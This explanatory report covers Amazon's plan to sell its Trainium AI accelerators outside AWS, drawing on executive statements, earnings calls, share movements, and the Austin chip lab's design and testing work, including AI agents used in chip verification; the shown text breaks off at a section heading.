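# Amazon's plan to sell Trainium AI chips outside its own cloud

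## What is Trainium, and how do customers get it today?

In June 2026 Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's AI models and chips, said the company was in talks to sell Trainium, the AI chip it designs, for use in other companies' data centres. In October Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said Amazon intends to offer the chip outside its own cloud late in 2027.

For now, customers can only rent Trainium chips, which they do through Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that sells computing power over the internet. AWS keeps the chips in its data centres and pays for the electricity, and customers pay for the time they use.

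### What the chip is for

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and building or using one mostly means multiplying and adding them. An ordinary processor does this slowly. An AI accelerator is a chip that does many of these multiplications at once. The most widely used kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, and a glossary from Amazon attributes their popularity in AI to the same ability to do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia makes the GPUs that most of the industry relies on. Trainium is Amazon's own accelerator, which has a different design but does the same work.

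That work comes in two phases, training and inference. Training builds the model by running enormous amounts of data through the chips and adjusting the model's numbers until its predictions improve. For a leading model, this can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Because inference continues for as long as the model has users, the cost of each answer matters a great deal. DeSantis expects inference to take up most AI computing, as Amazon (2026) reported from a conference that September.

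The name Trainium is a little misleading. Amazon's first AI chip, Inferentia, was for inference, and Amazon promoted the original Trainium for training. Large language models then changed what customers needed, and Trainium took on both jobs. According to The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators*, AWS seemed to be sidelining Inferentia.

### Why companies want an alternative to Nvidia

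Interest in Trainium comes mostly from the price of Nvidia's GPUs. They cost up to $40,000 each, according to Goldman (2025) in *Inside Amazon's stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet*, and a single data centre may need tens of thousands of them. At the top price, 50,000 GPUs would cost $2 billion, not including the building or power lines.

In his letter to shareholders, which Amazon published in April 2026, Jassy wrote that nearly all AI had so far run on Nvidia's chips and that customers wanted better price-performance, meaning more computing for each dollar. He claimed that Trainium2, the second generation, had a price-performance advantage of about 30% over comparable GPUs, which is Amazon's own figure. He also cited the precedent of general-purpose computing, almost all of which ran on Intel's processors until Amazon introduced a cheaper one of its own in 2018.

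Amazon also has its own motive, since it buys huge numbers of Nvidia chips and each Trainium it installs can replace some of those purchases. Goldman says Amazon wants to rely less on Nvidia and have more control. The analysts she cited in 2025 thought Amazon's chips tended to be a generation behind Nvidia's in performance, so the chips appealed more for their cost than their speed. Another obstacle was CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, for which developers had already written much of their AI software.

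AWS is keeping Nvidia GPUs alongside Trainium, and customers can rent either for AI computing. At AWS's annual re:Invent conference in December 2026, chief executive Matt Garman said the company had built the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would add two million more over two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

### From design to rental

Annapurna Labs, a chip design company that Amazon bought in 2015, designs Trainium. Amazon has no factory that could make it, so it relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The Next Platform reports that TSMC produces Trainium3 on its 3-nanometre process. (The number is an industry label for a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer.) Nafea Bshara, a co-founder of Annapurna, told Goldman that delivering a new cutting-edge AI chip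 takes 18 to 36 months.

The finished chips go onto custom circuit boards, which go into racks in AWS data centres. Amazon also wires many chips together to work as one machine, which it calls an UltraServer. The Trainium3 version holds up to 144 chips.

Trainium is one of three chip families that Amazon now designs for these buildings, and Schultz, in *How Amazon became one of the world’s top chip companies*, divides the labour among them as follows:

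- Trainium trains and runs AI models.
- Graviton is a general-purpose processor, for websites, databases and everyday applications.
- Nitro handles the networking, storage and security of AWS's servers.

The distinction matters when Amazon publishes figures for its "chips business", because those figures cover all three families.

Customers rent Trainium through EC2, AWS's server rental service. They rent by the "instance", a server or a share of one that they start and stop remotely. The largest first-generation Trainium instance contains 16 chips. RunsOn, which tracks AWS's prices, lists it at $21.50 an hour on demand, or about $1.34 per chip. It lists a typical price of $2.15 an hour for the same instance on the "spot" market, where AWS rents out idle machines at a discount and can take them back at short notice. When AWS opened the first generation to customers, it set no minimum commitment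 and charged no upfront fee for on-demand rental, according to insideHPC's *AWS Announces GA of EC2 Trn1 Instances for ML Model Training* (2022).

Larger users book capacity in advance. AWS offered Trainium2 through Capacity Blocks, which let a customer reserve machines for a set period. The biggest users sign multiyear contracts measured in gigawatts of electrical capacity. Amazon (2026) reported commitments of about two gigawatts from OpenAI, starting in 2027, and up to five from Anthropic. According to The Next Platform, Jassy said in late 2025 that a small number of large customers were using most of the Trainium2 capacity. Contracts of that size have their own terms, so the posted hourly price is a poor guide to what these customers pay.

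Many people also use Trainium without choosing it. Companies pay to use ready-made AI models through Bedrock, an AWS service. Bedrock runs most of its inference on Trainium, and companies don't need to know which chip handles their requests.

Under all these arrangements, the customer never owns or touches a chip. AWS owns the boards, racks, cables and cooling equipment, and its staff decide when to repair or replace them. Annapurna sets the voltages and clock frequencies and watches for early signs of failure. Rami Sinno, Annapurna's engineering director, told Goldman that if the monitoring system detects a risk, it shuts the chip down and starts another in its place.

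The customer does control the software and the data. Neuron, Amazon's software for programming Trainium, gives developers access to the chip's full instruction set, so a skilled team can tune its programs closely to the hardware without physical access to it. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) explains that Amazon designed Nitro so that its own employees cannot access a customer's data.

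DeSantis sees this division of labour as the main convenience of the cloud. "You don't have to build a server and build a supply chain," he said at the September conference. The arrangement also leaves Amazon with most of the financial risk. Jassy wrote in his April letter that AWS pays for land, power, buildings and chips between six months and two years before it can bill for them, and that it expects chips to stay useful for five or six years. If demand falls in the third year, a customer renting by the hour can stop renting, but AWS still owns the chip. A multi-year contract moves part of that risk to the customer, and a sale would move nearly all of it.

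### The generations so far

Published dates for the first Trainium differ by two years because some writers count from its announcement in 2020 and others from its entry into service in 2022. Jassy, who then ran AWS, announced the chip at re:Invent in December 2020, and Waters (2020), in *With Trainium Chip, AWS Lowers Cost Barrier to Machine Learning Training*, reported that it would come out in 2021. Instead, a preview was announced that year, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS makes Trainium EC2 instances generally available*. On 10 October 2022 Amazon (2022) declared "general availability", which means that a product has left preview and customers at large can rent it.

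Trainium3's dates are just as easy to confuse. ITPro's *What is AWS Trainium?* (2026) dates its unveiling to December 2025, but SiliconANGLE's *AWS unveils next-gen Trainium3 custom AI chips and cloud Trainium2 instances* (2024) shows that Amazon had presented it a year earlier. Amazon made Trainium3 UltraServers available to customers in December 2025. Jassy writes in his letter that the chip began shipping at the start of 2026, which fits his earlier forecast that fuller volumes would arrive then.

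| Generation | Amazon announced it | Customers could rent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trainium (first generation) | December 2020 | October 2022 |
| Trainium2 | November 2023 | December 2024 |
| Trainium3 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
| Trainium3SR (Trainium3 paired with a second chip for faster inference) | December 2026 | Limited preview from December 2026 |
| Trainium4 | December 2025 | Expected in the second half of 2027 |

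Trainium2 and Trainium3 each reached customers about a year after Amazon announced them. The first generation took 22 months and missed its original date. Trainium4 will take at least 19 months if it arrives on schedule, in the same half-year that Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside AWS. EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027* (2026) notes that Amazon has not disclosed the specifications of the systems it would supply, so it is unclear whether either plan depends on the other.

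### Renting, selling and how Amazon counts the money

Customers who rent Trainium pay AWS to use hardware that AWS keeps. In an external sale, Amazon sells the hardware for use outside AWS, and the buyer has to provide the building, electricity and cooling. Jassy said that customers had urged Amazon "to make it available outside of AWS" and that it intends to do so, wording that would cover a lease as well as a sale. Headlines such as TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) described the plan as a sale.

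Amazon often uses the term "run rate" in statements about its chips. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. For example, AWS had sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Amazon (2026) multiplied by four to get a run rate of $184 billion. AWS had not yet earned that much in any year.

A revenue commitment is spending that a customer has contracted for but Amazon has not yet earned. AWS's backlog of these commitments stood at $578 billion in October 2026, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, an account of Amazon's earnings call by 鲍 (2026). That is roughly three years of AWS's sales at their current pace. Amazon also said that commitments for Trainium and for Graviton had each grown more than twentyfold in a year.

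Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Trainium chip rents for $1 an hour and customers use it for 8,000 hours a year. Amazon collects $8,000 a year, or $40,000 over five years, from which it pays for the building, power and repairs. If Amazon instead sells the chip for $20,000, it collects half as much but receives it all at once, and the buyer pays the running costs.

After one quarter, the rented chip has brought in $2,000, an annual run rate of $8,000. The sold chip has brought in $20,000, an annual run rate of $80,000, though Amazon would have to sell three more chips that year to reach that figure. If the renter had signed a five-year contract on the first day, Amazon would have had a $40,000 revenue commitment that day but no revenue yet.

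The same effect helps explain two numbers in Jassy's April letter. He put the run rate of the chips business, including all three chip families, at more than $20 billion. He added that it would be about $50 billion if the business stood alone and, like other chip companies, sold the chips it produced that year. That figure includes sales to AWS, so it is not an estimate of what outside companies would spend. Schultz writes that the actual run rate had passed $25 billion by the time Amazon reported its second quarter, with all of Trainium's share still coming from rental.

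## What has Amazon said about selling Trainium, and who said it?

In less than seven months, Amazon went from saying it was possible that it would sell Trainium outside its cloud to giving a date for doing so. The main statements came from Jassy and DeSantis.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker and occasion | Strength of the statement | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 April | Jassy, letter to shareholders | "quite possible" | None |
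| 29 April | Jassy, answering an analyst on the first-quarter results call | "a good chance" | "over the next couple years" |
| 18 June | DeSantis, interview with Bloomberg in Paris | Talks have begun | None |
| 30 July | Jassy, answering an analyst on the second-quarter results call | "a real chance" | "in the future" |
| 29 October | Jassy, opening remarks on the third-quarter results call | "We intend to do so" | "late in 2027" |
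| 29 November | DeSantis and his engineers, Bloomberg feature | Tests and sales planning under way | Late 2027 |

Jassy was vaguer about the timing of external sales in July than in April, but in October he gave a date instead of talking about chances. The October statement also carries more weight because he raised the subject himself. On the two earlier calls, he discussed external sales only when an analyst asked about them.

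### The April letter and the first question about it

In his letter of 9 April, Jassy wrote that it was "quite possible" Amazon would sell racks of its chips to third parties. A rack is the tall cabinet that holds a data centre's servers. The same letter contained the $50 billion estimate for a standalone chips business, which gave investors a reason to take the remark seriously. Bloomberg Law reported the news the same day in *Amazon Is Considering Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* (2026), and Jassy's wording supports little more than "considering".

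On the results call of 29 April, Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, asked when Amazon could sell racks, given that it was already short of capacity, and how big the opportunity was. In MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Jassy called the idea "very much a possibility" and then talked mostly about the shortage. He said various companies would take as many Trainium chips as Amazon could make, so it had to decide how many to give to existing customers and how many to keep for sale as racks. It also had to decide how many of the existing customers' chips to provide with AWS's cloud services and how many to provide on their own.

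He ended by saying "there's a good chance we're gonna sell racks over the next couple years." He did not say how big the business might be.

Jassy's hedging in April was mostly about supply. On the same call he said that Trainium had more than $225 billion in revenue commitments, that Trainium2 was "largely sold out" and that Trainium3 was "nearly fully subscribed". Customers had also reserved much of Trainium4, which was still about 18 months from broad availability. Any rack Amazon sold to an outside data centre would therefore leave one fewer for its cloud customers. His remark about existing customers also means that the first outside buyers could be companies that already rent Trainium from AWS.

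### DeSantis's interview in Paris

On 18 June, Bloomberg published an interview with DeSantis, who was in Paris for VivaTech, a technology conference. He said that Amazon had begun discussions about selling its AI chips for use in other companies' data centres but declined to name potential customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon in Talks to Sell Chips in Bid to Undercut Nvidia* (2026). He explained in general terms that Amazon viewed AI infrastructure "as rapidly evolving" and was "constantly looking at ways to get to more customers."

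His title at the time was senior vice-president for AI, chip design and quantum computing, according to ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026). He was describing his own department's business, so he was in a position to know whether talks had started. But he didn't say who the talks were with, so no second party could confirm how serious they were.

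Two Chinese reports recounted the interview at more length: *亚马逊高管证实洽售自研AI芯片 与英伟达争夺数据中心市场* (2026), from the financial news agency 财联社, and 杨's *剑指英伟达！报道：亚马逊洽谈向其他公司出售自研AI芯片*. Both say that DeSantis attributed part of the interest to growing demand outside the United States for computing under local control. The clearest example is Europe, where some people want to rely less on American technology or stop using it entirely. The AI boom has also increased demand for "sovereign cloud" services, which generally keep data and computing inside one country to satisfy its laws.

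An organisation that owned its Trainium machines could keep them in its own building and have its own staff run them. It would still depend on an American company for the chips, so a sale would meet the demand for local control better than the demand to avoid American technology. DeSantis said at VivaTech that the push away from American suppliers had not so far affected AWS's business. By his account, Amazon was not opening these talks to replace lost customers.

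He also said that Trainium3 was "largely sold out" and that Trainium4, due the following year, had attracted strong demand. Jassy had described Trainium2 as "largely sold out" seven weeks earlier. Since Trainium3 had almost sold out, the sales talks were presumably about chips that Amazon had yet to make.

DeSantis dismissed the worry that external sales would take revenue from the cloud business, citing the large shortage of AI computing. He also said Amazon had added more Graviton processors to its systems over the previous three years than any other type of chip.

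The reports differ on how far DeSantis committed Amazon. In April Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said Google would supply its own AI accelerators to selected customers for their own data centres. According to 财联社, DeSantis said Amazon would follow this model. 杨 draws the same parallel but does not attribute it to DeSantis. A promise to follow Google would be much firmer than an announcement that talks had begun, and firmer than anything Jassy said in July. Because the report of that promise is a Chinese paraphrase of an interview with an English-language news agency, it is safer to conclude only that Amazon was in talks.

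### Did the shares rally on the news?

Amazon's shares rose that Thursday, and later reports gave larger gains. At 11:06 a.m. New York time, Bloomberg Law reported a gain of as much as 1.8%, to an intraday high of $241.82. Less than an hour later, 杨 reported the shares up 2.56%, at $243.58. By 12:49 p.m., 财联社 was reporting a high of $244.32, a gain of nearly 2.9%.

The three figures are consistent, since each implies that the shares had closed at about $237.50 the day before. They measure the same rise at different points in the day. None is a closing price, and an intraday high shows the largest gain of the day.

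Most of the market rose too. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed 1.08% higher, and the more technology-heavy Nasdaq composite gained 1.91%, according to Reuters' *Wall Street rises as chip stocks rally, Iran deal eases inflation concerns* (2026). An interim agreement between the United States and Iran had helped ease oil prices and worries about inflation. Chip companies led the gains, and Intel jumped 10.6% after President Trump said that Apple would work with it. The day's gains recovered most of Wednesday's losses, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 6/18/2026* (2026).

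"Rallied" is therefore too strong a word for what Amazon's shares did. The 1.8% rise Bloomberg reported is slightly less than the Nasdaq's gain for the whole day. The highest of the three readings is only about one percentage point above the Nasdaq's gain, and that comparison favours Amazon because it compares Amazon's peak with the Nasdaq's close. Bloomberg attributed the rise to the news, which may well explain some of it, but investors were also buying other technology shares that day, and the figures do not separate the two effects.

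Investors in chip companies also showed no sign of alarm. The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which includes Nvidia, did better than the broader market. The index can rise even if Nvidia falls, so this does not show how investors judged the threat to Nvidia.

### July: still exploring

Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley returned to the subject on the results call of 30 July, asking when Amazon could sell Trainium to third-party data centres and how the return on investment would compare with that of AWS's main business.

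According to *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), StatementDog's transcript of the call, Jassy said that many customers were excited about using Trainium as currently offered, through AWS, and that a growing number also wanted the chips "separate from our cloud". He said Amazon was "actively having those conversations and exploring", and he thought there was "a real chance we'll do that in the future", but he gave neither a date nor a comparison.

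This answer is the best public evidence of how far the talks had got by the summer. Six weeks after DeSantis disclosed them, Amazon's chief executive was still using the word "exploring", and he did not repeat the timeframe of a couple of years that he had given in April.

The capacity shortage may explain Jassy's caution. Earlier on the call, he had said that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and that he expected the same in 2027. Customers had already reserved most of the capacity AWS was adding in 2027 and quite a bit of what it planned for 2028. If he had named a date for external sales, he would in effect have told those customers that some of the chips they were waiting for would go elsewhere.

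### What October committed Amazon to

Jassy had earlier spoken of chances, but on 29 October he stated an intention. In his opening remarks on the third-quarter call, he said demand for Trainium was so strong that customers kept encouraging Amazon to offer it outside AWS, and added, "We intend to do so late in 2027."

Shortly before that, he had said demand for older chips was holding up. 鲍 reports that short-term capacity on the previous generation of Trainium was selling for more than it had in the first half of the year. Amazon was therefore still short of chips when it made the announcement, and Jassy presented the shortage as a reason to sell them more widely, although in April he had treated it as a reason for caution. Both positions make sense if Amazon expects to have many more chips by late 2027, but he did not say how many it would set aside for outside buyers.

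Jassy's October sentence commits Amazon to very little. "Do so" refers to making Trainium available outside AWS, and the only other detail is a rough date. He gave no quantity or price and did not name a first customer, so delivering one rack to one buyer in December 2027 would meet the commitment.

Some accounts of the call make the commitment sound firmer. 鲍 gives two Chinese versions of the sentence. One stays close to the English. In the other, which is part of an AI-assisted translation of the whole call, Amazon plans to start external sales at the end of 2027. This version changes "intend" to "plan" and "do so" to "start external sales", which rules out the lease that Jassy's wording would allow.

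Amazon also opens its results calls with a legal caution. In October, as on the earlier calls, Dave Fildes, its head of investor relations, said that management's comments reflected its views on that day only and included forward-looking statements, meaning statements about what the company expects. He said actual results might differ materially. This caution is routine and no reason to think that Jassy was insincere. But his sentence was a public statement of intent, which binds Amazon much less than a signed supply contract would. Amazon could still delay or withdraw the plan, with some damage to its credibility.

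#### Which generation?

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, says Amazon will sell Trainium3 externally. That may turn out to be right, but Jassy's sentence and the surrounding passage in the translated transcript mention only Trainium, not a specific generation.

Going by the dates, the first chip Amazon sells externally could be Trainium3 or Trainium4. By late 2027, Trainium3 will have been shipping for almost two years, so Amazon will know how it behaves in large installations, which matters when another company's staff have to maintain it. Trainium4 is due at about the same time, but customers had already reserved much of it by April 2026, which would leave less for new buyers. Trainium3 is a reasonable guess for the first external sale, though Amazon had not promised it in October.

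#### The fall in the shares that evening

Amazon's shares dropped by more than 7% in after-hours trading on 29 October, as Bishop (2026) reported in *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*. The drop does not show what investors thought of the Trainium plan, because Amazon had just published its full quarterly results and several of the numbers were disappointing.

Earnings were $1.89 a share, below analysts' estimates and, according to 鲍, 3% lower than a year earlier. Total revenue and the midpoint of Amazon's sales forecast for the holiday quarter were also slightly below expectations. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after paying for operations and investments, was minus $42.4 billion over the previous 12 months, compared with plus $14.8 billion a year earlier. Millward (2026) reported in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* that Jassy expected capital expenditure of about $220 billion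 in 2026 and "meaningfully more in 2027".

The external sale was minor compared with these, since it was still about a year away and had no stated price or volume. The shares fell even though the same results included AWS's fastest growth in nearly five years.

### November: preparations begin to show

Bloomberg published a long feature on Amazon's chips on 29 November, the day before AWS's re:Invent conference opened. TechSpot summarised it the next day. The timing of the planned sales had not changed since October, but Amazon now said it would at first sell Trainium as complete, ready-to-use systems.

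The feature also reported that engineers led by Nafea Bshara, the Annapurna co-founder, and Ron Diamant were already testing Trainium in data centres that AWS had not built, and checking whether the chips worked with different kinds of networking equipment. An outside buyer may not have chosen the same surrounding equipment as AWS. The tests are better evidence that Amazon intended to sell the chips than anything its executives had said up to then, since a company that was only keeping its options open would have less reason to assign its chip engineers to them.

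DeSantis had recently brought back Mike Clayville, who helped build AWS's business with large companies, to develop a sales strategy. AWS has long sold computing time to such companies, but selling them hardware is different, and Clayville's assignment suggests that Amazon was still working out how to do it about a year before the planned start of sales. DeSantis told Bloomberg that the main challenge would be getting enough chips from TSMC.

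TechSpot writes that Jassy confirmed the plan on the October call and described it as a multibillion-dollar business. But in the opening remarks that 鲍 reproduces, Jassy put no figure on external sales, though he did use a similar phrase about Bedrock.

By November Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, had said that the chips business could become the company's fourth "pillar", alongside Prime, the online marketplace and AWS. DeSantis told Bloomberg that Bezos "might be saying out loud what I think we've been saying more quietly." Amazon may later sell its Graviton chips to outside data centres too.

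## What happens in Amazon's chip laboratory in Austin?

Annapurna Labs employs the engineers who would have to make Trainium work in other companies' data centres. Outsiders have mostly seen them at work in Austin, Texas, where Annapurna designs chips, tests them after they are manufactured elsewhere, and builds them into servers.

Erlichman gives a detailed account of the Austin laboratory in *Inside the lab where Amazon is taking on Nvidia*, which the Canadian channel BNN Bloomberg published on 24 June 2026 after he and a co-host, Caroline Lesley, spent a day there. Kris King, who runs the laboratory, and Ron Diamant, the chief architect of Trainium, did most of the explaining.

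Visitors describe the setting differently. Erlichman places the laboratory in an industrial park, while SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s secretive AI weapon* (2024) puts it on the ninth floor of a building in The Domain, an affluent part of the city. Their accounts of the inside are more alike, and most of it is ordinary office space with desks and whiteboards. Amazon says there are also three hardware laboratories and a miniature data centre. Goldman, who visited in 2025, saw a quiet workshop and a second room so loud that she needed earplugs.

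All these visitors were Amazon's guests, and its employees showed them round. Their accounts are good evidence of what equipment is in the rooms and what the staff say in public, but much weaker evidence of how good the chips are. For example, King told the news agency AFP that Trainium can cut the cost of AI models by up to 40% compared with GPUs, but visitors can't verify that by touring the laboratory.

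### From an Israeli start-up to a separate Amazon unit

Three veterans of Intel and Broadcom, both chip companies, founded Annapurna in 2011, according to Goldman. It began in Israel, in a home garage by Amazon's account. Amazon bought it in 2015 for a reported $350 million. Amazon's chips business takes in more than that each week, at the run rate Jassy gave in April 2026.

Amazon knew Annapurna's work before buying the company, because Annapurna and AWS had already collaborated on Nitro, including its hypervisor, the software that lets one physical server act as several separate ones. Graviton came next, and the AI chips were the third product line, so Annapurna had spent years designing chips for AWS's servers before it designed one for AI.

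Austin is only one of Annapurna's sites. Erlichman refers to other Amazon design centres, and Futurum Group's *AWS Chip Lab Tour* names Cupertino, California, as the other key site for chip development. Work that Amazon credits to Annapurna may therefore have happened outside Austin.

In December 2025 Amazon also moved Annapurna into an organisation under Peter DeSantis, who reports to Jassy and not to Matt Garman, the head of AWS. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) write in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Annapurna now has its own profit and loss account, and they trace the plan for external sales to this change. Their interpretation is plausible, because a chip unit inside AWS has little reason to equip data centres that compete with AWS, while a separate unit gains from selling to any buyer. However, Jassy's own explanation in October was that customers kept asking.

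### Designing the chip

Diamant told Amazon that Annapurna had reversed the usual order of work, in which engineers build a chip, fit it into a system and then write software for it. His team designs the full system first, then works backwards to the chip that suits it best. Software engineers write their programs while the chip is in development, so they and the chip designers can test hardware and software together and decide which should handle a given job.

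Annapurna's Rami Sinno told Semafor that "we take vertical integration to an extreme", meaning that Amazon designs every layer itself. Semafor described whole data centres engineered around the chips, down to the screws, copper wires and cooling fans. This helps Amazon as long as the chips stay in its own buildings, but some of the conditions the engineers designed for may not hold in another company's data centre.

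Annapurna's hardware engineers describe the stages of their work in *Bringing agentic AI to silicon development*, a post on the website of Kiro, Amazon's AI assistant for programmers. They start with a specification of what each part of the chip must do. They then describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog, which looks like computer code but defines hardware. This step is called register-transfer level (RTL) design because it defines how data moves between registers, which are small stores on the chip, at each tick of the chip's clock.

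Engineers then check the description before anyone makes a chip from it, a step called verification. One method is simulation, in which an engineer writes a "testbench", a program that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and checks the outputs. Another is formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a circuit has a required property. A complete proof covers every case, including those that nobody thought to simulate.

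All this is slow. Starting a commercial simulator, loading its libraries and running even basic checks can take minutes to hours, and the logs can run to millions of lines. The team also has a limited number of simulator licences, so engineers sometimes have to find out who is using them.

Once the description passes, engineers turn it into a physical layout of transistors and wires. They then release the final layout for manufacture, a step called "tape-out". Correcting a mistake in the circuits after that can mean making the chip again, so engineers do much of the checking beforehand.

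### AI agents as chip designers

Annapurna now gives some of this work to AI agents, which are AI models that can use software tools and carry out a task in several steps. In the Kiro post, Annapurna's engineers describe an agent that writes Verilog code and tests it with fast open-source tools that catch basic errors within seconds. Only code that passes goes on to the slow commercial simulators. Another agent can investigate a failed test by searching the test records, the specification and recent code changes. The engineers say this takes under a minute, compared with about 20 minutes for a person.

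They also report that the time to produce a testbench for a medium-sized module fell from 30 minutes to five. The 30 minutes was the average for a general-purpose AI agent without access to Annapurna's own tools, so the comparison does not show how much faster the new agent is than an engineer working alone. More than 80% of the hardware engineers had used the team's assistant in the previous 30 days, and over 30% used it daily. The post promotes an Amazon product, but those figures suggest that the assistant had become a normal part of the job.

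AWS described a more ambitious use at its re:Invent conference on 3 December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a group of agents ran hundreds of experiments in parallel to reduce the power used by a Trainium4 circuit that is important for training. Formal methods ruled out any version that no longer worked correctly. Simulation then estimated the speed and power use of the rest, and the agents used what they learned in each round to plan the next. Work that used to take months took less than a week, and the circuit became 30% more energy-efficient.

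The task suits agents because software can check whether each version works and simulate how much power it uses. The agents can therefore try hundreds of ideas without an engineer judging each one. Writing the specification is harder to automate because there is no comparable way to score decisions about what the chip should do.

凤凰网 calls this result one of the key reasons AWS raised its performance target for Trainium4 from six times Trainium3 to ten times. The result can explain only part of the increase, even if power limits the chip's performance and this circuit uses all of that power. Under those assumptions, doing 30% more work with the same energy would raise the target from six times to 7.8 times. If AWS meant that the circuit does the same work with 30% less energy, the target would rise to about 8.6 times. The rest must have come from other changes. AWS said it had made dozens,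 such as scaling numbers in hardware, which some chips leave to software.

### What comes back from Taiwan

TSMC makes the chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of the same chip. In Time's *Inside Amazon’s Race to Build the AI Industry’s Biggest Datacenters*, Sinno wrestles a Trainium2 wafer the size of a beach ball out of its box, drops it and laughs that it was "tens of thousands of dollars' worth of material". The wafer held about 100 chips, so if he was roughly right, each contained a few hundred dollars' worth of silicon. That excludes the cost of memory, packaging, testing and design.

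King showed Erlichman a Trainium3 chip beside a Trainium2. They looked almost identical, but TSMC had moved from a 5-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one, which let the designers fit more circuitry into the same area. Erlichman writes that this produced a 4.4-fold jump in performance, but AFP's Ávila writes in *Texas at heart of Amazon’s AI push in United States* that Trainium3 doubles the capabilities of its predecessor.

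Both figures can be right if the larger one compares UltraServers and the smaller one compares chips. A Trainium2 UltraServer has 64 chips and the largest Trainium3 version has 144, or 2.25 times as many. If each chip is also about twice as fast, the whole machine is about 4.5 times as fast. If so, more than half of the improvement came from wiring more chips together, and the smaller transistors contributed less than Erlichman says.

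### Switching on and testing

Engineers mount prototypes of a new chip on test boards, switch them on and check whether they start properly, a stage the industry calls "bring-up". Erlichman saw the rigs where engineers first run the prototypes, before Amazon orders chips in quantity. In the quiet workshop, Goldman watched one engineer start up chips on test boards while another looked through a microscope and adjusted tiny components with a soldering iron.

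During Erlichman's visit, Lesley asked King about some small dots on a chip, which were voltage probes that engineers use to check that current is flowing as intended. Voltage that is too low makes transistors switch more slowly, which can cause errors, and voltage that is too high wastes power as heat. Simulations can miss spots where the voltage drops under a heavy load.

Annapurna's engineers also build the circuit boards that hold the chips, and they repeat the tests at the chip, board and server levels. They vary the voltage and temperature because a part that works at room temperature on a bench may fail in a hot rack that runs day and night.

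Some faults appeared only when a customer tried the chip. In 2022 Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, asked for access to Trainium but declined to say what it planned to build. Tom Brown, one of its founders, told Goldman that some basic functions did not work correctly when he tried to run a few small neural networks. He sent Annapurna a list of the problems, and its engineers fixed them while he continued testing. Anthropic has advised Annapurna on the design of later chips.

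### Endurance tests

The loud room is for testing complete machines. When AFP visited in February 2026, the largest Trainium3 UltraServers were running there in a routine check before delivery, amid what Ávila calls "a deafening roar". Goldman saw a similar test of seven-foot servers the year before, with large fans cooling the air.

Mark Carroll, Annapurna's head of engineering, told Ávila that endurance matters because developing an AI model can take hundreds of thousands of chips working at the same time for weeks. If something fails, he said, "you have to go back, or even start from scratch". Even if each chip broke down on average only once in 100 years, a group of 100,000 would have nearly three breakdowns a day. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so after a breakdown they usually lose only the work done since the last copy, but the chips sit idle or repeat that work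 until training catches up.

The Austin laboratory probably can't test every machine Amazon installs. AWS added tens of thousands of AI accelerators in a typical week of 2026, according to 凤凰网. That total presumably includes Nvidia's GPUs, but even 10,000 Trainium3 chips would fill about 70 of the largest UltraServers. AWS uses robots to assemble servers for Trainium, Graviton and Nitro, and says this has raised hourly output and reduced the number of servers that need rework. So the machines journalists saw in Austin were more likely a sample, or early units of a new design, than a normal week's production.

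### How long a new chip takes

Carroll told Ávila that the first Trainium took about 18 months to create and the second took nine, and that Annapurna was "trying to maintain that pace". Carroll was probably counting only part of the time it takes to get a chip from idea to customer. Trainium2 reached customers 26 months after the first generation did, and even the shortest lead time Bshara gave Goldman is twice Carroll's nine months.

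Annapurna also works on more than one generation of chip at once. It was already designing Trainium4 in February 2026, two months after Trainium3 became available. The gap between Trainium3 and Trainium4 will still be longer than the gap between Trainium2 and Trainium3.

### Diamant on delivering servers

Erlichman asked Diamant whether Amazon might one day sell its chips to outside customers. Diamant replied that the company was "constantly having these discussions". He said it could rent out the chips through AWS by the hour, by the year or on a multiyear contract, "or we can deliver servers to our customers." Amazon was looking into it, he said, and had nothing to announce yet. He also said that Amazon was not trying to replace Nvidia.

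The article appeared six days after Bloomberg's interview with DeSantis, but Diamant may have spoken to Erlichman before that interview, so his caution is not a sign that Amazon was backing away from the talks. Asked about selling chips, he spoke of delivering servers. His team starts with the whole system and designs the chip to fit it, so a buyer who received only the chip would have to recreate much of what surrounds it.

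## How does a Trainium system work, and what will Trainium4 change?

Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. To multiply two matrices, a chip takes a row from the first and a column from the second, multiplies the numbers in pairs, and adds up the products to get one number in the result. Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns each takes about 550 billion of these small multiplications.

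Each multiplication is simple, and a modern chip has room for many thousands of multiplier circuits. Getting numbers to those circuits fast enough is harder, and most of Trainium's design deals with that problem.

### One multiplication, step by step

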